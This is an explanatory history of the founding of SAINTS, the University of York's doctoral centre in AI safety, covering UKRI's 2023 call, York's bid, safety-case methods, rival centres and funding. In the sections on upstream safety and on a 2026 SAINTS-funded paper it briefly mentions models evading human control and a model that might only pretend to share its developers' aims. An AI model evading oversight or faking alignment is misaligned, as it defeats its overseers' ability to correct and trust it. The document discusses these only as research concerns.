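# The founding of SAINTS, the University of York's doctoral centre in AI safety, 2022 to 2024

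## What the 2023 call asked for and how bids were judged

SAINTS is a centre at the University of York that trains PhD students in the safety of AI systems. It won its funding in a national competition in 2023 and took its first students in September 2024. Its subject, according to its full title, is the lifelong safety assurance of AI-enabled autonomous systems. These systems use AI to act or decide with limited human control, as self-driving cars do. Safety assurance means using evidence to build and maintain justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its setting.

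UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most UK government research funding, ran the competition. It funds Centres for Doctoral Training (CDTs), which admit PhD students in yearly cohorts and give them shared training alongside their own research. The students take an assessed taught programme, and UKRI expects them to keep learning from students in their own and other years until they finish.

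UKRI also supports PhDs by other routes, such as doctoral training partnerships, which give universities flexible funding for studentships. Donelan (2024), writing to a House of Lords committee as science secretary, said that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's seven research councils, funded about 1,000 of these studentships a year. A cohort needs its own staff and courses, and the funder hopes to gain breadth from it. According to UKRI's *Funding opportunity*, the text of the 2023 call, the country needed both people who could invent new AI methods and cross-disciplinary experts who could apply AI safely in a particular sector. UKRI did not assume that every subject needed a cohort, so each bidder had to argue that its subject did.

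UKRI had held one earlier round for AI centres. In February 2018 it was inviting bids for 10 to 20 centres (Bournemouth University, 2018), and it later put £100 million into 16. (UKRI's documents differ on whether the investment dates from 2018 or 2019.) According to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Camrose, 2023), those centres accounted for 1,000 PhDs, and their last cohort had started by December 2023. Without a second round, the programme would have had no new students in autumn 2024. York led none of the 16 centres, according to UKRI's list, so it entered the 2023 competition as a newcomer.

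### The conditions

The government announced up to £117 million for the new round in its Spring Statement of 2022, according to slides that UKRI (2023) showed applicants in January. UKRI planned to support 10 to 15 centres. Each grant would last 102 months, with six months of preparation followed by five yearly cohorts on four-year doctorates. UKRI expected at least 50 students per centre and normally at least 10 a year, and would accept fewer only where the nature of the training justified it. York and a team at the University of Nottingham each proposed 60. The Nottingham bid, TOLERANCE CDT's *TOLERANCE Case for Support* (2023), proposed that UKRI fund 40 of the students and that the university and its partners fund at least 20.

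A bidder needed a pool of "around 20 to 40" supervisors, most of them with international standing and a record of supervising doctorates. One applicant pointed out that several existing centres had far more than 40. In written answers after the January webinar, UKRI (2023) explained that the range was a minimum, with no upper limit on supervisors or yearly intake. No more than 30 per cent of the students recruited could be international, whoever paid for them.

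Leverage is the cash or in-kind support that a centre raises from its university and partners on top of the UKRI grant. UKRI set no minimum for the AI centres, because partners in, say, the arts and the defence industry have very different means. EPSRC, which was running a separate £324 million CDT competition at the same time, required cash worth at least 20 per cent of studentship costs. But UKRI told applicants in January that earlier CDTs had typically attracted 20 to 40 per cent on top of its investment. It added that these figures had formed the basis of discussions on the business case for the new round, so a sensible bidder would have treated them as a target.

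No organisation could lead more than two outline bids, although it could join any number as a partner. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2022) explains that such limits were meant to keep workloads down, at UKRI and in universities, so that the quality of review did not suffer. The limit left part of the selection to the universities. C2D3's *Restricted call* records that Cambridge held an internal contest for its two places. At another university, a team proposing a centre in geospatial AI had to win its institution's backing with a ten-minute, four-slide pitch. The team's online diary, Geospatial AI CDT's *Co-creating training for the next-generation of Geospatial AI experts*, follows the bid from first idea to submission, but no centre of that name got through UKRI's first stage. It is unknown how many proposals were dropped before UKRI saw them.

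UKRI promised to treat new and existing centres alike. It set no quota for either and gave reviewers no information of its own about the existing ones. This equality was only procedural, because existing centres could cite their achievements, as UKRI expected them to, while new centres had to find other evidence.

### The priority areas, and two meanings of "responsible"

Every bid had to address at least one of seven priority areas:

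- health
- science and research
- creative industries
- defence and security
- environment and energy
- sustainable agriculture and food
- responsible and trustworthy AI

Bidders could add either of two cross-cutting themes, business productivity or the use of AI in government policy and public services. The call covered the applications and implications of AI. Work on AI's mathematical and computational foundations, with no clear application in a priority area, belonged in EPSRC's competition, and UKRI reserved the right to move bids between the two.

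York's proposal fit best in the seventh area, which UKRI defined as research into secure, safe and reliable AI that people can understand, trust, and investigate when it fails. Students would need technical knowledge and an understanding of what UKRI called sociotechnical aspects, such as fairness, bias and ethics.

UKRI also required all the centres, whatever their subject, to train students in responsible AI. A centre for AI in farming had to teach its students to consider fairness, privacy, reliability, transparency and accountability when they designed a system, and had to explain on a single page how it would do this. Its students would still write their theses about farming, whereas students in a centre for responsible and trustworthy AI would write theirs about those questions. The call describes the latter area as "research-focused", and when an applicant asked in January what this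 meant, UKRI replied that the term was there only to mark this difference.

Some bidders evidently struggled with the distinction. After the first round of judging, UKRI advised teams in this area to explain how they understood it and which parts they would teach.

UKRI wanted graduates who could "develop and apply" AI techniques. An applicant asked whether this meant that everyone had to be able to code, or whether a centre could also train specialists in ethics, law and policy. UKRI answered, also in January, that the technical depth would depend on the discipline, the priority area and the student's background, which left room for a safety centre to admit people who were not computer scientists.

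### The outline stage

UKRI opened the call on 29 November 2022, and outlines were due by 4pm on 23 February 2023. For each outline, the panel saw an application form and a three-page case for support, with sections on the centre's vision, the student training experience, and management and pastoral care. Bidders also filled in a form on costs and expected cash leverage, which was for UKRI's office only, but they did not need letters from partners.

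A panel of academics, training managers and users of research met on 25 and 26 April and applied three equally weighted criteria. "Fit to call" covered the vision, its match with the priority areas, the skills of the eventual graduates and the national need for them. "Student training experience" covered the cohort approach, the partners' role in the training and preparation for varied careers. The published sub-points for the third, "centre management and pastoral care", covered the team's ability, diversity and capacity to supervise, but not pastoral care. UKRI addressed this in January, saying that it wanted a wellbeing framework that would leave all students feeling supported and part of the cohort.

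UKRI also weighed the spread of bids across the priority areas. In January it expected to invite no more than 30 teams to the next stage, but it later published summaries of 32 successful outlines, including York's (UKRI, 2023). The number of outlines submitted does not appear in that document or in UKRI's guidance for the second stage. UKRI had said that Grants on the Web, EPSRC's public database of funding decisions, would show how many it invited and how many it declined, but no total has been found, so the first-stage success rate cannot be calculated.

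UKRI generally expected no more than ten named investigators, the people who would run the centre, and asked for a strong justification for a larger team. The summaries show that York's outline named eleven and the University of Exeter's twelve.

### The full proposal

UKRI told teams the outcome on 4 May and opened the second stage on 9 May, with a deadline of 4pm on 13 July. Most teams got no individual comments, but at a webinar on 19 May UKRI (2023) passed on general points from the outline panel. It advised teams to explain the need for 50 or more students, with evidence where possible, and to say why a CDT was the right way to train them. It also advised them to make the AI content clear and set out what each member of the management team would do.

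In January UKRI mentioned only minor changes to teams' plans, such as replacing one investigator. By May, in its answers from the second webinar, UKRI (2023) allowed teams to add investigators and partners who would strengthen the centre, and to change their costs by more than 10 per cent if they could justify it. The vision and scope had to stay as they were in the outline.

Bidders had to submit much more paperwork this time. The main document was a ten-page case for support. They also sent the application form, a one-page cover letter that only UKRI would see, a two-page strategy on equality, diversity and inclusion, the single page on responsible AI, a one-page financial form and two pages justifying the resources. Each host university supplied a signed statement of up to three pages, agreeing to underwrite the partners' contributions, because UKRI wanted the basic centre to survive even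 if a partner's money never came. Each partner wrote up to two pages on what it would contribute and how it had helped to shape the bid. UKRI refused letters that only expressed general support.

UKRI said it would reject, without exception, any proposal that broke its formatting rules, which required single-spaced 11-point Arial or an equivalent sans serif typeface and margins of at least 2 cm. Calibri and Arial Narrow were unacceptable. UKRI would also reject a full proposal from a team it had not invited. If a team filed an attachment under the wrong document type, UKRI might return the application, or the panel might never see the attachment, in which case UKRI would not reassess the bid.

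Panels judged the full proposals on five criteria, again of equal weight.

| Criterion | Main points for the panels |
|---|---|
| Quality of the student training experience | Cohort training, assessed coursework for students from different disciplines, training in responsible research, preparation for a range of careers |
| Research training environment | Enough active research and supervisors in the field, the team's track record, facilities, work with partners and users |
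| Added value | Contribution to UK skills in the priority area, national or regional need, leadership in the field |
| Inclusive research culture | Equality and diversity, supervision, mentoring and wellbeing, careers of staff as well as students |
| Resources and management | Ability to run a large investment, independent advice, value for money, plans for more leverage, monitoring |

The originality of the proposed research is not a separate criterion. Research strength is assessed mainly under the second heading, which counts for a fifth of the assessment, so a university with excellent AI researchers but a vague plan for looking after students could expect to lose to a better-organised rival.

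### From ranking to decision

UKRI left out postal review, the usual step in which specialists send in written reports on a bid. Donelan later assured the Lords committee that all proposals had undergone "rigorous independent peer review", which for these centres can only mean review by panels. The first panel was due to meet in the week of 4 September to read the proposals and choose topics for questioning, which UKRI planned to send to the teams a week later. Interviews followed on 20 and 21 September. Lancaster University's *UKRI EPSRC AI Centre for Doctoral Training Interview Panel*, a staff member's record of serving on an interview panel, confirms these dates.

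UKRI wanted interviewers who knew AI and the relevant disciplines, and others who had run CDTs or managed large investments. Non-academic research managers took part in the peer review of CDT bids for the first time (Douglas, 2024, *Review of the involvement of PRISMs in the 2023 UKRI/EPSRC CDT call*).

Several panels held interviews. Each combined the pre-interview assessment with its own, ranked its bids, and divided the ranking into bands of similar quality. UKRI compared the lists across panels, a step it calls "tensioning", so that a high rank meant much the same in each.

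UKRI considered the balance of bids across the priority areas as well as their rank. An advisory board drawn from across the organisation approved the decisions on the basis of quality, fit to the priority areas and the make-up of the whole portfolio. When asked in May whether each area would get at least one centre, UKRI did not promise this. It had already said that it might consider geography when choosing whom to invite to the second stage, meaning where a centre's work would have an effect and not only where its host university was. UKRI could therefore pass over a bid in an area with many bids for one of similar quality, or even slightly lower rank, in an area with few.

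This was a real risk for York because, judging by titles and summaries, at least five of its rivals were also bidding in responsible and trustworthy AI. They included King's College London, which already led a centre in safe and trusted AI from the first round, and a Heriot-Watt team that wanted to train people to build dependable robots. With 32 bids for 10 to 15 places, the average chance of success was about 31 to 47 per cent, so York needed a high rank. It also needed a subject that UKRI would not think it had already covered by funding a rival bid.

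## Why York proposed a centre on lifelong AI safety

York's full proposal is confidential, so its reasoning has to come from the one-page summary of its outline that UKRI published in May 2023. Ibrahim Habli, a York computer scientist who specialises in safety-critical systems, led the bid. His team began from the idea that much of AI's benefit depends on its ability to adapt to changing conditions, and that in many uses a failure could directly cause harm, often on a large scale. The argument then went roughly as follows:

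1. AI systems change after release. Engineers retrain them from time to time, or the systems go on learning from new data as they run.
2. Their surroundings change too. Users adapt their behaviour, and organisations adjust their rules, as they find out how well a system really performs.
3. People then change how much trust, responsibility and autonomy they give the system. The team's example was a car that goes from supervised to fully autonomous driving.
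4. A demonstration of safety at the design stage therefore does not last, and somebody has to know how to keep the system safe for the rest of its life.

York proposed to address the shortage of safety staff by training PhD students. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a shortage does not by itself call for PhDs, and a master's degree or a professional course might be enough. Doctorates would make sense if safety methods were still incomplete, and York's own published guidance suggests that they were.

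The team illustrated its argument with an AI service for cancer screening. Clinical pathways, the routes patients take through tests and treatment, vary between regions, and doctors' understanding of pathogens, such as the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, improves over time. The service would need to adapt to both while remaining safe for patients and without building in health inequalities along racial or socio-economic lines.

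York researchers had used cancer screening as an example before. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) suggested expressing acceptable risk as rates of true and false positives, which would depend on how well human experts do the same task and how closely someone checks the system's output. Suppose a hospital introduces screening software on the understanding that a doctor reviews every scan, but later, short of staff, drops the review for scans the software marks as clear. The software hasn't changed, but no one now catches the cancers it misses, so the old error rate may no longer be acceptable. Retraining could cause a different problem if it improved accuracy on average but reduced it for a group with few scans in the new data.

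### Safety cases

The main product of safety assurance is usually a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets goals, and the developer chooses how to meet them and has to defend the choice. This suits a fast-changing technology because detailed rules would soon be out of date.

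A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each. In an example from the AMLAS guidance, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when it is 50 metres away. Engineers cannot test a neural network directly against that requirement, so they might require that every box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. They can check this on test images, and must then explain in the safety case why meeting the narrow requirement helps to satisfy the broad one.

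Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases, a long-used method that York proposed to extend to AI, have weaknesses. They can become mere paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Critics also point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation, and industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible.

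### The two research themes

*SAINTS CDT*, the University of York's page of answers for applicants, lists two research themes for the centre. The first is the lifelong safety of AI-enabled autonomous systems. It includes safe retraining, monitoring, checking that a system remains socially and ethically acceptable, and "dynamic" safety cases, which engineers update while a system is in use.

A project at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a York research centre with many of the same staff, illustrates the problems. The University of York's *Our research priorities* describes a group of ground robots, aerial vehicles and robot arms that researchers are developing to monitor and maintain sites such as a solar farm. The researchers want to find out how to assure robots that continue to learn, and how to transfer assurance from one setting to another. A safety case for one solar farm might rest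 on assumptions about terrain or weather that are false at another.

The second theme is safety as systems become more autonomous. Students may study how people and AI share a task, how control passes between them, what explanations people need, and how to preserve human responsibility. Another project at the same research centre concerns an AI tool that could help intensive care clinicians decide how to wean patients off ventilators. Researchers are studying how clinicians make these decisions now and what information they would need from the tool. Even an accurate tool would be safe only if clinicians could recognise and overrule its bad recommendations.

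### What York could offer as evidence

York had been working on these problems since 2018, when the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds safety research, set up the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP). Its team came to see a need for PhD graduates in AI safety assurance, according to the foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*. The programme is now the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. It is unclear how much money it had received by the time of the bid. The foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* mentions a £10 million partnership but also lists a £13.9 million grant covering 2017 to 2028.

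The programme's best evidence was probably its two published methods. AMLAS, from February 2021, is a procedure for building a safety case for one machine-learning component, such as a pedestrian detector. It has six stages:

- defining the scope of the safety case
- setting safety requirements
- managing the data
- training the model
- verifying it
- deploying it within the larger system

Each stage ends with a template for part of the argument, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure. If the detector fails its tests in fog, for example, they may need to collect more data or reconsider the requirement. People outside York were using the method before the bid. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a Swedish team applied it to an emergency braking system for cars and counted 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process requires.

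SACE, short for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, followed in July 2022 and deals with the whole system in its surroundings. One of its eight stages covers what happens when a system leaves the conditions its designers defined. A self-driving car, for instance, would have to detect that it had reached the limit of those conditions, then safely hand over to a human or take another action that keeps the risk low. Richard Hawkins, who co-wrote both methods, explained in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* that the AMLAS safety case fits inside the larger SACE one.

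Both methods left gaps where York wanted its students to work. AMLAS is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before release, which excludes systems that keep learning in use. The top claim in a SACE safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but the activities in the guidance all take place before deployment. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues kept this limit when they revised *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* in July 2026. So York had detailed methods for the period before release and much less for the years afterwards, which is a better argument for doctoral research than the need for skilled staff.

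York researchers have since filled some of the gaps. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extended AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. In March 2025 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) launched the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, which combines AMLAS and SACE with arguments about ethics and about general-purpose AI models.

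All eleven members of the founding team worked at York:

| Field or role | Members |
|---|---|
| Computer science, AI and safety engineering | Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid, Colin Paterson, Richard Wilson |
| Human-computer interaction | Ioanna Iacovides |
| Law | Phillip Morgan |
| Philosophy and ethics | Thomas Stoneham, Zoe Porter |
| Sociology | Jennifer Chubb |
| Health economics | Cynthia Iglesias Urrutia |
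| Operations and partnerships | Ana MacIntosh |

The mix suited the subject, since engineering alone cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable or who should answer for an accident. It also brought in people with doubts about the technology. Jennifer Chubb, who leads the centre's training in responsible AI, asks in the University of York's *Meet Dr Jennifer Chubb* whether some areas that do not yet use AI need it.

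How York presented all this to the panels is unknown, so any match with UKRI's criteria is inferred. The evidence looks strongest on the research environment. York had two published methods, an established group, and a place for the students in its Institute for Safe Autonomy. On added value, the team could point to a skills gap it had found through its own work with industry. It could also connect the subject to the "responsible and trustworthy" priority area, and the summary includes the argument that nobody should trust an unsafe system, whatever its other merits. AAIP was evidence that York could manage a large, long-running investment.

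York's record on student training was probably weaker, as it had not led an AI centre before. In the summary, York promises supervisors from several disciplines and experience with companies and safety regulators, but does not mention student wellbeing or diversity. It must have covered these elsewhere in its application, because UKRI required it.

### Which harms AI safety should cover

Habli's team thought of safety as a property of a system in use, which is not the starting point for everyone in AI safety. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". On this view, an engineer cannot say much about the safety of an image classifier without knowing what it is for. Misreading a road sign in fog is a hazard in a self-driving car but may not matter in a photo album.

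The bid summary does not mention large language models or the possibility of a global catastrophe. When the government announced the award in October 2023, just before an international summit on the most advanced AI, Habli said that methods for dealing with safety already existed and that "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". In a University of York staff profile, probably from after the centre opened, he hoped that billionaires and politicians would get bored of the "existential risk narrative" so that others could work on realising AI's benefits and reducing its harms. In his 2024 paper, which is more balanced, he objects to both an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats" and the deliberate downplaying of pressing safety concerns.

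There are good reasons for York's emphasis. AI in cars has already hurt people. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Investigators can study such accidents, and engineers can change their designs. Nobody has comparable evidence about how an AI system might cause human extinction.

Those who prioritise the most capable general models reply that waiting for such evidence could be fatal. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, feared that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth (quoted in Fearnley and Habli, 2025, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*). There is also a practical argument for examining the model itself before anyone builds a product on it. A general model has thousands of uses, many of them unknown to its developer at release, and if it can help someone build a weapon,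 it may do so in any of them.

Existing methods may not be enough for that job. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) lists sixteen arguments that a developer might use to show that an advanced AI system is safe. It rates each argument on its practicality, the confidence it could provide, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems, and gives none of them full marks on all three. This counts against Habli's remark about the wheel, at least for such systems.

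Extreme risks are also hard to assess in the usual way, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recognise that if there is even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. They turn to a principle from UK safety regulation, under which a developer must reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This may not solve the problem, because hardly any effort would be disproportionate if the possible loss were unlimited.

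The two approaches have more in common than the rhetoric suggests. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls York's traditional work "downstream" safety because it assesses systems in the settings where people use them. "Upstream" safety concerns the general model, including its ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The paper looks for ways each could help the other. For instance, safety engineers have long studied how a common cause can make several protections fail at once, which could help in judging the guardrails on a language model.

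The centre's suggested reading for applicants also draws on both. Alongside AMLAS and papers on law and sociology, it includes "Concrete problems in AI safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that helped set the agenda for research on advanced AI. One problem it discusses is how a system should behave when conditions differ from those in its training, which is close to the main question in York's bid.

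In its bid, York said that a cancer-screening service should avoid health inequalities, which already went beyond the traditional idea of safety as Fearnley and Habli describe it. Their baseline is safety engineers' older concern with harm to health, property and the environment. They find that the concept has since widened to include both systemic injustice and existential risk, and they decline to say whether this is progress. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would count any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. They point out that a field's boundaries affect which researchers the public and politicians treat as experts.

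The centre has since begun its own work on catastrophic risks. In a 2026 paper funded by SAINTS, Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rely mainly on tests of the finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they pass tests. They sketch a safety case that covers development, deployment and the period afterwards. It addresses the dangers that a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it might only pretend to share its developers' aims.

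## The award: twelve centres and what the money pays for

On 31 October 2023, less than six weeks after the interviews, UKRI named York's centre as one of twelve new AI centres at 16 universities. The twelve would share £117 million from UKRI. Their partners included IBM, AstraZeneca and Google, and UKRI valued the partners' contributions at a further £110 million in cash or in kind.

The AI Safety Summit, where politicians and experts discussed the most advanced AI systems, opened at Bletchley Park the next day. The competition for the centres had opened eleven months earlier, so they were not a response to the summit, though official announcements linked the two events.

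### The winners

UKRI did not sort the winners by subject. Going by their titles, they fall into five rough groups:

| Subject | Centres |
|---|---|
| Safe, responsible and citizen-centred AI | York (lifelong safety assurance); Heriot-Watt with Edinburgh (dependable robotics); Edinburgh (responsible language processing); Northumbria (citizen-centred AI) |
| Health and biomedicine | Imperial College London (digital healthcare); Edinburgh (biomedical innovation) |
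| Environment and food | Oxford (environment); Southampton (sustainability); Lincoln with Aberdeen, Strathclyde and Queen's University Belfast (farming and food) |
| Media | Surrey with Royal Holloway (digital media inclusion) |
| AI for many fields | Bristol (practice-oriented AI); Manchester with Cambridge (decision-making for complex systems) |

Edinburgh leads two centres, the most any university could win, and is a partner in a third. No centre's title mentions defence and security, one of the call's seven priority areas, although a centre in another field may do some work on it.

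Twelve of the 32 invited bids (37.5 per cent) won. Swansea University and King's College London both had AI centres from the first round, but neither university is on the new list.

### The bids closest to York's

Two of the bids competing with York's in responsible and trustworthy AI also won. The summaries UKRI published in May show that both had much in common with York's bid.

Heriot-Watt's centre was probably the closest to York's in subject. Its team argued that engineers had designed much of the AI now entering robotics without safety in mind. Its leader, Helen Hastie, had directed two earlier doctoral centres in robotics, and the team listed more than 80 partners and over £15 million of robotics equipment. Both bids were about machines that can hurt people, but Heriot-Watt put more weight on getting robots out of the laboratory and into use, while York focused on keeping systems safe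 once they were in use.

Edinburgh's successful bid was about natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots and voice assistants. The team pointed out that people use these products in ways that their developers never modelled in the lab, which is close to York's argument about changing surroundings. But the bid focused on different harms, including biased data and the loss of human autonomy. It also covered language models, which York's summary had left out. Its proposed partners included Google, Meta and Microsoft.

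King's College London, again with Imperial, proposed a centre in "Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence", but the bid did not win. Nor did two bids with similar titles, "Human-centric Responsible AI System Development" and "Trustworthy Responsible Artificial Intelligence". The panels' reasons are not public.

The King's proposal resembled York's in several ways. It offered supervisors from more than one discipline, teaching in law, philosophy and social science, and extra support for students without a background in computer science. If it had won, York would have had a direct competitor for students.

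### Was York's programme the first?

King's and Imperial were already training PhD students in safe AI at their centre, the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI. It specialises in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge explicitly, for example as logical rules, instead of leaving a system to find patterns in data. According to the centre's *PhD programme* page, developers can verify explicit models and guarantee that solutions based on them are safe and correct.

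Suppose engineers describe every position a warehouse robot can occupy and the rules by which it moves. A program can then check whether any permitted sequence of moves ends in a collision, but the guarantee holds only if the description is accurate. If the engineers assumed a dry floor and the real one is wet, the robot may follow every rule and still hit someone. York's approach is broader but gives less certainty, because it combines many kinds of evidence about a system in its actual setting, and some of that evidence will be incomplete.

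King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019) describes a four-year PhD programme that also gives students a grounding in the ethical, social and legal implications of AI. By April 2024 the centre had welcomed its fifth cohort, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Training the next generation of experts*. It was also advertising places for October 2024, a month after York's first students were due to start. The advertised places are surprising because a minister had told Parliament that the first-round centres' last cohort had already begun. The centre may have paid for them with leftover or outside money.

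The University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023), published that December, nevertheless calls SAINTS the UK's "first and only multidisciplinary PhD programme" to focus solely on AI safety.

York's claim depends heavily on the word "multidisciplinary", which it can reasonably use because it admits lawyers, philosophers, sociologists and economists to do doctoral research in their own fields. Students at the older centre, run by King's and Imperial, learn about law and ethics, but their research is mainly about AI techniques. The word "solely" distinguishes the two programmes less clearly. The older centre covers trust as well as safety, but York's own bid called safety "in some sense the ground zero of trust".

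York has since published a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. Its November 2025 advertisement for new students, *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, uses "first multidisciplinary" and leaves out "and only". Another York page drops "multidisciplinary" and describes SAINTS as the UK's first PhD programme "wholly dedicated to the safety of AI". That stronger claim is hard to defend unless trust counts as a separate subject, since King's and Imperial had started years earlier. A safer claim is that SAINTS was probably the first UKRI centre to bring together doctoral researchers from so many disciplines to work on AI safety.

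### Mistakes about the £117 million

The £117 million is for all twelve centres, although a press release from one of York's partners attributed the whole sum to York. The university's own announcement, *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023), got this right. A month later, the University of York's *Sociology to play lead role in multidisciplinary centre for doctoral training* (2023) correctly described SAINTS as "part of" the investment.

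The £118 million skills package reported that day includes the £117 million for the centres. The remaining £1 million matches the budget for AI Futures Grants, a scheme to help AI researchers with the cost of moving to the UK. The UK government's *Britain to be made AI match-fit with £118 million skills package* presents the full sum as a boost to skills funding, and the business news site Bdaily's *Britain to be made AI match-fit with £118m skills package* (2023) repeats the text.

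The £117 million dated from the 2022 Spring Statement, and the October press release describes it as "previously-announced". The new information in October was which centres would get the money.

The partners' £110 million includes in-kind support, such as the use of facilities or an expert's time, so the centres cannot spend all of it. UKRI required bidders to estimate the monetary value of each in-kind contribution, and that value had to match the partner's letter.

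The £110 million is 94 per cent of the grant money, far above the 20 to 40 per cent that UKRI gave applicants as a guide. The first AI round also exceeded that range. According to UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*, the round's £100 million attracted £78 million from partners and £23 million from universities. The guide range may count only cash, or it may reflect doctoral centres outside AI.

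### What a grant covers

A grant's 102 months leave no slack, because the last cohort is due to finish just as they run out.

In the call, UKRI offered to fund "100% of the full economic cost", which is misleading. Full economic cost normally includes a share of a university's buildings and central services, and the same call ruled these out. In its answers to applicants in May, UKRI explained that training grants do not follow that model. It pays all of the costs on an approved list and nothing towards the others. The main rules come from the call and from cost guidance that UKRI (2023) issued to bidders:

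| | UKRI pays for | UKRI does not pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Stipends, tuition fees at the UK rate, research expenses | The higher part of international fees, college fees, standard laptops |
| Staff | Time spent running the centre | Time spent supervising research, general university staff |
| Training and facilities | Shared courses, cohort activities, access to computing, small equipment | Buildings, overheads, any item of equipment over £10,000 |

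Supervision is probably the most important omission for York. The university can charge the grant for the hours that Habli and his colleagues spend managing the centre, but it has to use its own budget to pay for the time its multidisciplinary teams spend supervising students.

UKRI gave conflicting advice on international fees. In its guidance of 16 May, it said that universities must not charge UKRI-funded students the extra amount. In its answers from the webinar three days later, it said that students could pay the extra amount themselves, or the university could waive it or find another sponsor.

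A studentship consists of a stipend, the tuition fee and a budget for research costs such as travel. If UKRI money goes towards a studentship, it must cover at least half of the total over four years. The split can vary from year to year. A company could pay for the first two years and UKRI for the last two, or the company could pay the fees and part of the stipend throughout.

Partners can also fund a student completely. UKRI calls these students "incorporated". They belong to the cohort and must get the same experience as everyone else, but the grant pays only for their share of the training and other centre activities. The total number of students at a centre therefore does not show how many UKRI funds. York's split is unknown, but Lincoln, for example, proposed to train 60 students, of whom UKRI would fund 40 and industry and the universities would fund 20.

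Other doctoral students with separate funding may take part as "aligned" students. The centre can, for example, invite them to a lecture it is already giving, but it cannot charge the grant for any extra cost. It also cannot count self-funded students as leverage.

York allows eight years for a part-time PhD, so a student who started in 2028 would finish around 2036, about four years after the grant was due to end. UKRI will extend a grant in such cases but will not add money, and during the extension the centre can spend the grant only on the part-time student's stipend, fees and research costs. York would have to pay for any staff or shared activities that were still needed.

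### York's share and the students' stipends

The size of York's award is unknown. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter, McDermid and colleagues, 2025), a paper on self-driving trains, acknowledges support from SAINTS under grant number EP/Y030540/1. No entry for that number has turned up in Gateway to Research, UKRI's public database of grants, so the best available figure is an average.

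The £117 million averages £9.75 million for each of the twelve centres, or about £1.15 million per centre for each year of the grant. If York received the average, it would have £162,500 for each of its 60 planned students. UKRI spent about £100,000 per student in the first round, before adjusting for inflation.

York's figure could be well above or below the average. Some centres may have more students or richer partners, and UKRI was willing to pay clinical salaries for doctors training as researchers, which would make a health centre more expensive. Bidders had to calculate their costs at 2023–24 rates, and UKRI added an allowance for inflation when it made the awards, so York's original request would not show exactly what it received.

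The University of York quotes a minimum stipend of £19,237 a year, tax-free, in its FAQ for applicants. Paying 60 students at that rate for four years would cost about £4.6 million, or 47 per cent of an average award. If UKRI funded all 60 in full, the remaining £5.1 million or so would have to cover fees, research expenses, courses, staff and any rise in the stipend. If it funded only 40, as at Lincoln, their stipends would cost about £3.1 million.

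The rate has already risen. York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* page lists £20,780, and for 2026 entry the university advertised £21,000 to international students and £31,000 to those who qualify for UK fees.

The extra £10,000 comes from TechExpert, a government pilot that will support 500 UK doctoral students in fields such as machine learning, quantum technology and cyber security. A copy of the government's page kept by govdiff (2025) lists SAINTS among the participating centres and gives the aim as making a doctorate more financially viable for talented graduates. According to the University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025) page, the science department pays for the top-up and UKRI administers it. The top-up should therefore not reduce what SAINTS can spend from its original grant. Students who receive it must spend up to ten days a year on additional activities, such as promoting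 careers in technology. International students in the same cohort will have about two-thirds of the income of those with the top-up.

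## Recruiting and starting the first cohort in 2024

York had less than eleven months between the award and the start of the centre's first academic year. According to the university's announcement, applications opened on 13 December 2023 and closed at midday on 17 January 2024. Applicants therefore had five weeks, including Christmas, to find the new programme and apply.

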